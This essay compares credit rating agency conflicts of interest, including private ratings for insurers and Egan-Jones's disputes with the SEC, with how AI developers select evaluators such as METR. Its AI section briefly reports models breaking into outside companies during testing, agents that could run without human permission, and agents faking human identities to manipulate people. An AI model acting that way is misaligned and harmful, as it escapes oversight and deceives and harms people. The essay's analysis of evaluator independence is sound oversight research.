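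The danger is smaller when investors are large. If the value of a rating grows in proportion to an investor's holdings, an investor with 13 times the usual holdings would pay the whole $100,000 alone. Skreta and Veldkamp think this might be realistic because institutions buy most complex credit products. They describe a trade-off between quantity and quality, in which investors buy fewer but more reliable ratings.

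Share prices also don't immediately reflect all the information in ratings. Nguyen and colleagues tested a strategy of selling shares after downgrades by Egan-Jones and buying after upgrades by issuer-paid agencies. When shares were held for one month, the strategy beat three alternatives by an average of up to five percentage points a year, adjusted for risk. Abnormal profits lasted for at least six months, so a subscription could be worth paying for even though some of the information reaches non-subscribers.

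Investor-paid agencies must also compete with issuer-paid agencies, whose ratings are free to investors. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models this competition. In the model, the investor-paid agency is more accurate but can't take over the market, because subscribers pay the fee whether or not they invest, others use its ratings without paying, and issuers and their agencies adjust to the competition. Bongaerts concludes that investor-paid ratings reduce total welfare because two agencies do the same work.

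That conclusion seems too harsh if Egan-Jones makes S&P more careful, as Xia found. But much of that benefit goes to investors who rely on S&P's published ratings without paying Egan-Jones, so subscriptions will bring in less than the service is worth to the market as a whole.

Investors still pay for other kinds of financial information. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) gives the examples of independent equity research and environmental and social ratings sold to asset managers. It argues that issuer payment must have economic benefits, since it has lasted despite its known conflicts of interest, but that these benefits don't always outweigh the advantages of investor payment.

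### Two subscriber-paid agencies that switched

Two other small agencies show how strong the commercial incentive to charge issuers can be. LACE Financial and Realpoint both sold ratings to subscribers when they registered with the SEC in 2008. Both changed owners in 2010; LACE became Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Realpoint became Morningstar Credit Ratings. According to an SEC order (2026), both successors decided to move towards charging issuers so they could expand.

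Issuers can afford to pay more than subscribers because an issuer keeps the whole benefit of a good rating. If a better rating lowers the yield on a $500 million security by 0.04 percentage points, the issuer saves $200,000 a year. The benefit of an accurate rating is spread across all investors, many of whom would not have subscribed.

One obstacle was the ten-percent rule, which bars an agency from rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last fiscal year. An agency with net revenue of $5 million would reach the limit with a $500,000 fee from a single deal. KBRA and Morningstar started with commercial mortgage securities, where a few arrangers brought most of the deals, and told the SEC that the rule would stop them from competing with the large agencies. The SEC gave KBRA a temporary exemption in 2011 and Morningstar one in 2012, then extended each twice,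 reasoning that new competitors would improve rating quality.

The SEC thus helped two agencies leave the subscriber-paid model to promote competition, although in models of rating shopping, adding another agency for issuers to hire can make ratings worse. The argument for the exemptions was that without them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch might have dominated the market even more.

The switch succeeded commercially. Morningstar's parent company bought DBRS in 2019 and combined the two rating businesses, and DBRS and KBRA became the main challengers to the big three in asset-backed ratings. Their success shows that issuers will pay for an alternative, but not that the agencies' ratings became more accurate.

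Regulatory uncertainty may have discouraged others from trying the subscriber-paid model. In *Competition in the Credit Rating Industry*, Gellert and Caragata complained on behalf of Rapid Ratings that the SEC was sending mixed signals about how it would treat small and subscriber-paid agencies. Egan-Jones still produces subscription ratings, but it now also promotes itself as a market leader in private ratings that clients commission.

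## When the investor who pays also wants a high grade

Having investors pay for ratings keeps an agency honest only if those investors want accurate grades. A US life insurer may prefer a generous grade, because a higher grade lets the insurer hold less capital against the same bond.

This conflict is sharpest for private ratings, also called private letter ratings. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these count the same as published ratings for capital purposes.

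### What a higher grade saves an insurer

Until 2021 the NAIC had only six capital charges for bonds, so an insurer had to hold as much capital for a bond rated AAA as for one rated A-. The NAIC then divided the grades into 20 categories, each with its own charge. The table shows the capital an insurer must hold for a $100 million bond, before a discount for diversification. The current figure for BBB comes from The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, and those for BB+ and BB- from *Market Knows Best*, a Chicago Fed paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026).

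| Rating | Capital before the reform | Capital since the reform |
|---|---:|---:|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A- | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Under the old charges, moving up one notch from BB+ to BBB- saved $3.2 million, but moving up from A- to A saved nothing. The reform reduced the savings from the first kind of step and introduced savings for the second, so insurers now have a reason to want a better grade almost anywhere on the scale.

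Suppose an insurer's analysts think a $100 million bond deserves a BB+, and the insurer pays a price that reflects this. After funding costs and expected losses, the insurer earns $500,000 a year on the bond. With a BB+ rating, the required capital is $3.15 million and the return on it is 16%. If an agency rates the bond BBB, two notches higher, the required capital falls to $1.5 million and the return rises to 33%.

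The insurer could instead use the $3.15 million to support $210 million of such bonds. Its owners would keep the extra profit in good years, but policyholders would have half as much capital protecting them for each dollar of bonds.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of investor-paid ratings, bias falls because investors use the ratings to decide how much to bid. An insurer that wants a high grade may have little need for the agency's opinion. The regulator relies on the grade but neither pays for it nor chooses the agency.

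Keeping ratings secret removes another check on the agencies. When the SEC discussed private ratings in March 2026, it noted that outsiders can't easily identify problems with ratings they never see. S&P became more careful after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies, but a rival can't put that kind of pressure on an agency whose grades are secret.

Private ratings are not a clean test of investor payment, however, because the agency's client may be an insurer, or it may be a company or fund manager that wants to raise money. Some fund managers own insurers, so the same group can arrange a loan and buy it. The studies of private ratings don't separate bonds by who paid the agency, so they are better evidence about buyers gaining from a high grade than about buyers paying for the rating.

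### Growth after the capital rules changed

Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, which Institutional Investor summarises. According to IMF figures in the Institutional Investor article, smaller, specialised agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in each year.

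Insurers that use private ratings say they need to keep sensitive information confidential. Publishing a rating also matters less when only a few investors will ever hold the bond. But the reform of the capital charges changed who used private ratings, which we would not have expected if confidentiality were the only motive.

Gschossmann and colleagues measured each insurer's exposure to the reform by how much its capital requirement would have risen if the new charges had applied to its old portfolio. An insurer whose exposure was one standard deviation higher increased the privately rated share of its bonds by an extra 0.77 percentage points, which is large compared with the average share of 1.57% before the reform. The effect was strongest among insurers with little spare capital.

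Drexler and Polacek found a similar pattern using insurers' portfolios from 2017, when the NAIC disclosed the planned charges. Among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, each percentage point added to the average capital charge went with an extra 11 percentage points of assets in privately rated bonds by 2021. But the increases differed between insurers by much less than a point. The average charge rose by 0.37 points for the most affected tenth and by 0.17 points for the least affected tenth, which implies a gap of about two percentage points in the share of assets held in privately rated bonds.

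The two studies disagree about what happened next. Drexler and Polacek found that the effect had disappeared by 2025 and suggest that stricter NAIC rules made inflated ratings harder to get. Gschossmann and colleagues found that it was still growing at the end of 2024.

The reform also explains only a small part of the boom. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that it created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt by the end of 2024, about 8% of life insurers' privately rated bonds. Most of the growth must have had other causes, such as the general expansion of private lending and fund managers buying insurers.

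### Comparing private grades with other grades

The NAIC's own analysts assess bonds that do not qualify for an automatic designation. In a 2024 report, the NAIC compared their assessments of 109 securities with private ratings the same securities later received. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, a figure that also appears in Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use*. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

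After objections from the industry, the NAIC withdrew the report "to undergo further editorial work". It had not published a new version by June 2026, according to The Royal Gazette.

KBRA, one of the main providers of private ratings, pointed out that the sample covered only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. The sample's small size is not the main problem, because if the gaps had a standard deviation of three notches, a random sample of 109 would usually give an average within about 0.6 notches of the true average.

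But the sample was not random, because an insurer that already has a designation from the NAIC's analysts has the most reason to pay for a private rating when it expects a better grade. The average gap therefore probably overstates the inflation in private ratings as a whole, though it is still what we would expect if insurers were shopping for ratings.

The Columbia study found the same pattern in the insurers' annual filings. When a bond moved from the NAIC's analysts to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell. Again, the insurers may have moved only the bonds they thought the NAIC had graded too harshly. The NAIC's analysts may also have been too strict, so neither comparison can show which grade was right.

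Gschossmann and colleagues compared publicly and privately rated bonds from the same company in the same quarter, so they didn't have to rely on the NAIC's opinion. The capital charge was about 1.9 percentage points lower for the privately rated bonds, or $1.9 million on a holding of $100 million. The charge also fell when a bond switched from a public rating to a private one.

Two bonds from the same company can differ in risk. A lender with collateral usually loses less in a default, and collateral backs 42% of insurers' privately rated bonds by value, compared with 25% of their publicly rated ones. Gschossmann and colleagues controlled for the bonds' terms, but such controls may miss details of a privately negotiated contract.

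### Whether the bonds lose more

The Columbia researchers also counted later impairments, which are write-downs an insurer records when it no longer expects to recover a bond's full value. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, although the rate was below 1% for both. The researchers translate this difference into two or three notches, so a private BBB carried about the same risk of impairment as a public BB+ or BB.

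Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. If the private ratings had been accurate and the bonds had then suffered unexpected losses, we would expect more downgrades as the bonds deteriorated.

Drexler and Polacek used a different measure, counting a bond as defaulted if an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, which corresponds to ratings from CC to D. Among bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, they found:

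| Bonds at purchase | Privately rated: defaults | Privately rated: share defaulted | Publicly rated: defaults | Publicly rated: share defaulted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment grade | 34 | 0.88% | 53 | 0.17% |
| Below investment grade | 30 | 1.32% | 119 | 1.65% |

After adjusting for the bonds' grades and other characteristics, they estimate that privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default. For bonds rated BBB+ or better, the gap was 1.3 points, which they equate to three rating notches. They found no clear gap for lower grades.

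The estimate of 1.3 points has a standard error of about 0.4, so the true gap could plausibly be from 0.5 to 2.1 points. The unadjusted gap for all investment-grade bonds is 0.7 points, which shows how much the estimate depends on the adjustments. But the measure may miss some failures, because a privately rated bond usually reaches the lowest category only when its agency downgrades it, and a slow agency could keep a failing bond out of the count.

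Buyers seem to have ignored the ratings and priced the extra risk correctly. Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar publicly rated bonds with the same grade. When they compared bonds with similar yields instead of similar grades, a private rating no longer predicted default.

But investors also want higher yields on bonds that are hard to sell, so an unusually high yield does not prove that a grade is inflated. Drexler and Polacek estimated this extra yield from the prices that insurers received when they sold bonds. If insurers sold an entire issue, the yield would rise by about 0.47 percentage points more for a privately rated bond than for a publicly rated one. By their rough calculation, the extra default risk accounts for another 0.57 points. Gschossmann and colleagues estimated that privately rated bonds yield 0.95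 points more than public ones with the same rating, and this gap must also include some compensation for illiquidity.

### KBRA's objections to the Columbia study

KBRA published a detailed reply by three of its executives, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), to the Columbia study. KBRA has a commercial interest in the matter, but several of the reply's objections are sound.

Most importantly, the study did not account for the size of each loss. If 0.8% of privately rated bonds became impaired and lost a quarter of their value, while 0.4% of publicly rated bonds became impaired and lost half, the expected loss would be 0.2% in both cases. Private bonds could plausibly lose less when impaired because they more often have collateral. That would fully justify the private ratings if they measure expected loss, but not if they measure only the chance of default.

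Cox and colleagues are also right that the study can't compare agencies, because its data don't show which agency rated each bond. Morningstar, which owns DBRS, makes the same complaint. A careful agency may therefore share the blame for a careless one's ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bonsall and others that found Egan-Jones's ratings more optimistically biased, but that finding doesn't show how KBRA or DBRS performed.

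A weaker objection to using impairments as a measure is that they are accounting decisions, not defaults or downgrades. Insurers have reason to avoid write-downs on all their bonds, but avoiding them is probably easier when a bond has no visible market price. If so, the study would understate the losses on private bonds. Drexler and Polacek also found a gap in defaults without using impairments.

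The study inferred the two-notch gap instead of observing it, as Cox and colleagues complain. Any test based on outcomes has to make a similar inference, because nobody can observe a bond's correct grade. Converting outcomes into notches is uncertain because so few bonds suffer losses.

Cox and colleagues have a stronger case against the study's capital estimate. The Columbia researchers calculate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings performed as well as public ones. Cox and colleagues put the figure at about $4 billion and point out that it assumes a two-notch downgrade for every privately rated bond. Yet the study's strongest evidence concerns bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of the total.

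Drexler and Polacek's results add to this doubt, because they found the gap in the safer bonds but not in the riskier ones. Both studies found that private ratings understate risk, but at different points on the scale, so a uniform cut is hard to justify.

KBRA also argues that the shortfall is trivial, since $4 billion is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. That percentage is correct, but the shortfall looks larger when compared with the minimum capital that regulators require. According to the reply, insurers have $753 billion of capital, which is 868% of the regulatory minimum. The minimum is therefore about $87 billion, and $4 billion would raise it by 4.6%. The industry as a whole would still be far above the minimum.

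The insurers with the largest holdings matter more than the average. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that private ratings cover 36% of the portfolio at Blackstone-owned Everlake and 24% at Apollo's Athene. Gschossmann and colleagues found that six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds at the end of 2024. Heavy use doesn't prove that an insurer is weak. MassMutual, whose share is also 24%, told The Royal Gazette that its private credit investments had consistently outperformed public markets.

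Two of KBRA's remaining objections concern the explanation for the gap. Using data on analysts' careers and education, the Columbia researchers suggested that agencies specialising in private ratings have less experienced analysts. Cox and colleagues reply that nobody has linked those characteristics to the accuracy of ratings, and that the large agencies had many experienced analysts before 2008. They also say that the study's evidence for a lack of market discipline relies heavily on very few bonds with both kinds of rating. Both objections are valid, but neither explains the difference in losses.

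### Egan-Jones and the ten-percent rule

As Egan-Jones expanded from subscriptions into private ratings, it came into repeated conflict with the SEC.

The ten-percent rule, which limits how much of an agency's revenue one client may supply, applies whether that client is an issuer or an investor. When the SEC adopted it in 2007, some commenters wanted it to let agencies manage the conflict of interest instead. The SEC refused, reasoning that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial towards a client whose departure would cost it so much income.

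In June 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had willfully violated the rule and ordered it to stop. The firm and its founder, Sean Egan, settled without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

Criticism grew as the private ratings business expanded. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Egan-Jones about its methods and staffing, citing reports that about 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private credit investments. That is roughly 150 per analyst, though the workload depends on how long they had and how complex the investments were.

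Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (November 2025) reported that SEC enforcement lawyers were investigating whether Egan-Jones and some of its executives had exerted improper commercial influence on ratings. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the investigation.

Michael Brawer, Egan-Jones's chief risk officer for more than four years, also alleged that the firm had pressured analysts to alter ratings to win clients. In 2024 he sued for wrongful termination, claiming that it had fired him for trying to raise concerns with regulators. The firm denies his allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025). Brawer has since set out to build a competing agency, so he has a commercial interest in the matter.

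If his account is true, it describes catering. But neither the investigation nor the lawsuit is a finding that Egan-Jones inflated any rating.

### One insurer's large order

In late 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings by the end of the year. The firm expected the order to raise that client's share of its annual revenue above 10%, so it asked the SEC for an exemption.

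A single order can cause this problem. A hypothetical agency earns $50 million a year, including $4 million (8%) from one insurer. If the insurer orders another $1.5 million of ratings, its share of the agency's revenue rises to 5.5/51.5, or 10.7%. The rule would then stop the agency from issuing or maintaining any ratings for that insurer in the following year. The insurer would lose ratings that its capital requirement depends on, and the agency would lose $5.5 million of business.

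Egan-Jones argued that an exemption would promote competition and better ratings. It called the client's request "unusual" and said the circumstances were "unique and not likely to reoccur".

The SEC refused in March 2026. It said the rule was working as intended because it reduced the risk that the client could substantially influence the agency. It added that if the order was unlikely to recur, as the firm had argued, enforcing the rule would do little lasting damage to the firm's business.

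The SEC also saw important differences from its earlier exemptions for KBRA and Morningstar. Those agencies had depended on a few arrangers, whereas Egan-Jones could find clients throughout the private credit market. They had also published their ratings, and most of the deals had ratings from other agencies too. Egan-Jones usually gave its private grades only to the client, which the SEC thought could increase the risk of undue influence. Egan-Jones publicly criticised the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

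The refusal is well reasoned, but the revenue limit is a crude safeguard. It protects an agency from one powerful client but not from a conflict that all its clients share. An agency with 11 equally large insurers as clients would comply, since each would supply about 9% of its revenue. If all 11 wanted generous grades, the agency would have the same incentive to provide them.

### The refusal to register two more classes

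Egan-Jones had also applied in October 2025 to regain its registrations for asset-backed and government securities, which the SEC had revoked in 2013. On the day it refused the exemption, the SEC (2026) opened proceedings to decide whether to reject this application too.

The SEC raised some of the same questions as in the earlier case. It asked when the firm had begun issuing such ratings and whether the certifications from its institutional clients were valid. It also doubted that the firm had enough money and management to produce ratings with integrity, particularly given past examinations by SEC staff.

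Sean Egan replied that the firm took its regulatory responsibilities seriously, that more than 10% of its staff worked on compliance, and that it had strengthened oversight by its board, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). That answers part of the concern about resources, but a large compliance team doesn't show that the firm has enough analysts.

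On 12 August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones in the two classes. The firm responded that it had applied at the request of clients and expected to be able to address any concerns. It remains registered to rate companies, financial institutions and insurers, and the NAIC still accepts its ratings, so it can continue to sell insurers private ratings in those classes.

Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute because the SEC sealed both sides' submissions to protect commercial information. The SEC's questions concerned the application and the firm's resources, so they don't establish whether the firm's private ratings were accurate.

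### The NAIC's power to challenge a rating

The SEC can regulate rating agencies' conflicts of interest, but US law forbids it to regulate the substance of their ratings. The NAIC can act against an inflated grade more directly because it decides which ratings count towards an insurer's capital requirement.

The NAIC's first step was to require more information. Since 2022, insurers have had to give it a report explaining the reasoning behind each private rating, though it did not fully enforce this until the end of 2024. An insurer that can't provide the report may have to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. For a $100 million bond with a private BBB rating, the required capital would rise from about $1.5 million to $23.8 million. This gives insurers a strong reason to supply a report, but a rating can still be inflated even if a report comes with it.

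Since 1 January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to contest a bond's rating if they don't consider it a reasonable assessment of risk. They can compare the bond with similar ones that other agencies have rated, compare its yield with those of bonds in the same category, or use the NAIC's own analysis.

The industry had fought the idea for years. A 2023 proposal would have let the NAIC's valuation office override a rating when its own assessment differed by at least three notches. According to Carrier Management (2023), fund managers and other industry groups strongly opposed it, and some insurers had already stopped buying certain deals until the rules became clearer. Their concern is partly valid, because insurers need to know how much capital a bond will require when they buy it. But if the NAIC always accepts the agency's grade, insurers have an incentive to look for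 a generous agency.

A three-notch threshold would catch gross errors but miss much of the inflation that researchers have found. In the earlier example, the agency rated a BB+ bond as BBB, a difference of only two notches, so the insurer would keep the whole saving. A lower threshold would catch more inflated grades but also more honest disagreements.

Comparing yields is a promising test, since Drexler and Polacek found that yields predicted default better than private ratings did. But the NAIC would have to allow for illiquidity. In their data, publicly rated bonds yielded an average of 1.68 percentage points more than Treasury debt if they were rated A-, 1.97 if rated BBB+ and 2.29 if rated BBB. Suppose a privately rated bond deserves its A- but pays an extra 0.47 points because it is hard to sell. It would then yield 2.15 points more than Treasury debt, which would make it look like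 a BBB+ or BBB bond.

The NAIC is also planning a wider review of the agencies themselves. According to The Royal Gazette, the review would test whether their ratings are appropriate and might bar agencies with persistent problems. The NAIC was still inviting comments on the proposal in June 2026.

Such a review could evaluate each agency separately, because the NAIC receives the rating letters and can see who issued them. That would address KBRA's fair complaint that the Columbia study grouped all agencies together. NAIC analysts could assess a random sample of each agency's ratings, which would avoid the selection problem in the withdrawn study. If the differences between their assessments and the agency's ratings had a standard deviation of three notches, 100 bonds from each agency would be enough to detect an average gap of one notch. The NAIC would still need to compare its assessments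 with later losses, since a large gap could mean that its analysts were too strict.

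## How AI developers choose and pay their evaluators

AI developers, like bond issuers, mostly choose their own evaluators, the outside bodies that test their models or audit their safety practices. Unlike rating agencies, evaluators don't give grades like AAA, and no capital requirements depend on their findings. They also need more cooperation from the developer than most rating agencies need from the issuer. Anyone can read a listed company's accounts, but only the developer can let an outsider examine a model before its release or see how its staff use it.

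Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Developers usually share non-public information under one-off contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. Their many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate advanced models, so some of them probably know such contracts first-hand.

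### Who pays

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might assess. Credit rating agencies have the ten-percent rule, which limits how much of their revenue can come from one client. AI evaluators have no comparable rules and no shared definition of independence. Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but people in the business agree. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible".

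METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published more than most evaluators about its terms with developers. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. These companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers measure and sell model use. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is enough for METR to work without developers' fees, but it still needs access to their models.

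Adan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the companies that supply the models can't withdraw it, but free credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control.

An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest over its own work, because if it investigates a failure in its own tests, it has a reason to find the cause elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies during testing. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) says that a contractor had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner, then began its own investigation.

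### METR inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters because a developer whose models help build their successors may improve its models faster than outsiders can assess them.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took about six months of work for one person.

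METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic was free to turn down any particular request. METR based its assessment on interviews and company records. It did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not give it access to them.

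Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

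Outsiders can check little of this. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work.

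That reason is plausible, because competitors would read a detailed account of what makes Anthropic's research faster. But a developer could give the same reason for removing evidence that embarrassed it, and readers couldn't tell the difference. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

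In this case the public got METR's conclusion without most of the evidence. That is better than a private credit rating, where the public sees neither the grade nor the reasoning. But researchers exposed catering in CDO ratings by comparing the published grades with the agencies' own assumptions, and that kind of test isn't possible here without the missing evidence.

The table compares this arrangement with the mortgage deals of the years before 2008.

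| | Mortgage security before 2008 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who lets the assessor in? | The arranger | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The arranger, usually only if it uses the rating | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens |
| Who controls the evidence? | The arranger supplies the loan data | Anthropic, which can decline requests and redact |
| Who controls publication? | The arranger can hire another agency and leave the rating unpublished | METR controls its conclusions |
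| What does a good result bring? | A lower interest rate and access to regulated buyers | Mainly a better reputation |

### Criticism that reached the public

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said the company might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

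Anthropic's public wording was accurate for its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, and Anthropic may have had newer models in use by then.

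An earlier review was harsher. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey because the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk. The report also relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

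Anthropic gave METR more access, whereas an issuer shopping for ratings would have dropped such a critic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

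Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement. The operational requirement is harder to meet because any evaluator that works inside a company needs the company's permission to stay. Anthropic also decides for itself whether an evaluator meets these requirements. It has chosen two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face.

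In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

The point about authority is hard to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away. Still, Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check. METR found real faults in two of Anthropic's risk reports and published them, though it can't make Anthropic act on them.

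### What METR left out of a four-company report

For a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop.

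The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But the companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of some of its information. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking for that approval. A company could therefore have read its assessment and then withdrawn, much as an arranger can read an indicative rating and go to another agency.

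Suppose ten developers join such a study and the evaluator finds a serious problem at three of them. If two of those three leave, the published report covers eight developers and describes a problem at one, or 12.5%, when the true share was 30%. Readers couldn't correct for this because they wouldn't know that anyone had left. Nothing suggests that a developer left METR's pilot, but the terms would have hidden a departure.

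METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator would in any case leave out a claim it couldn't defend. Even so, this resembles a mild form of catering. METR attributes it to its need for access, not to fees, so having someone other than the developer pay would not remove the pressure.

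### Government testers

A government body doesn't need developers' money either. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is government-funded (Moody 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*). It has published a report on an incident during its own security tests, in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The institute was evidently willing to publish something embarrassing about its own work, but that doesn't show what it would do with a finding that embarrassed a developer.

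The UK institute also has more technical independence than most. It and Singapore's institute led a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes. Adan and colleagues found that across three such exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks and translated test data for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record that it ran any models. An institute that only contributes in these ways cannot repeat the evaluation to check the result.

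The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. A developer can't shop among testers if the government does the testing, but if the scheme is voluntary, the developer could in principle refuse to take part.

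In practice, refusing may be risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the administration would disclose an unfavourable result.

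### What laws and bills say about choosing the auditor

Several American proposals would have the government license private auditors, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators do and can update their standards faster. But under the leading proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

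The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how each developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. A developer therefore couldn't hide an unfavourable audit from the government, which is an important difference from credit ratings. It could still choose an IVO it expected to be lenient, just as companies appear to choose rating agencies that have been generous to them before.

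Freedman and Hadfield support the bill and say it would create a market for independent verification. A larger market would ease the shortage of evaluators, but if developers choose their own auditors, it would also give them more options. The licence is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it can do so only if the government can recognise lenient auditors and is willing to revoke their licences.

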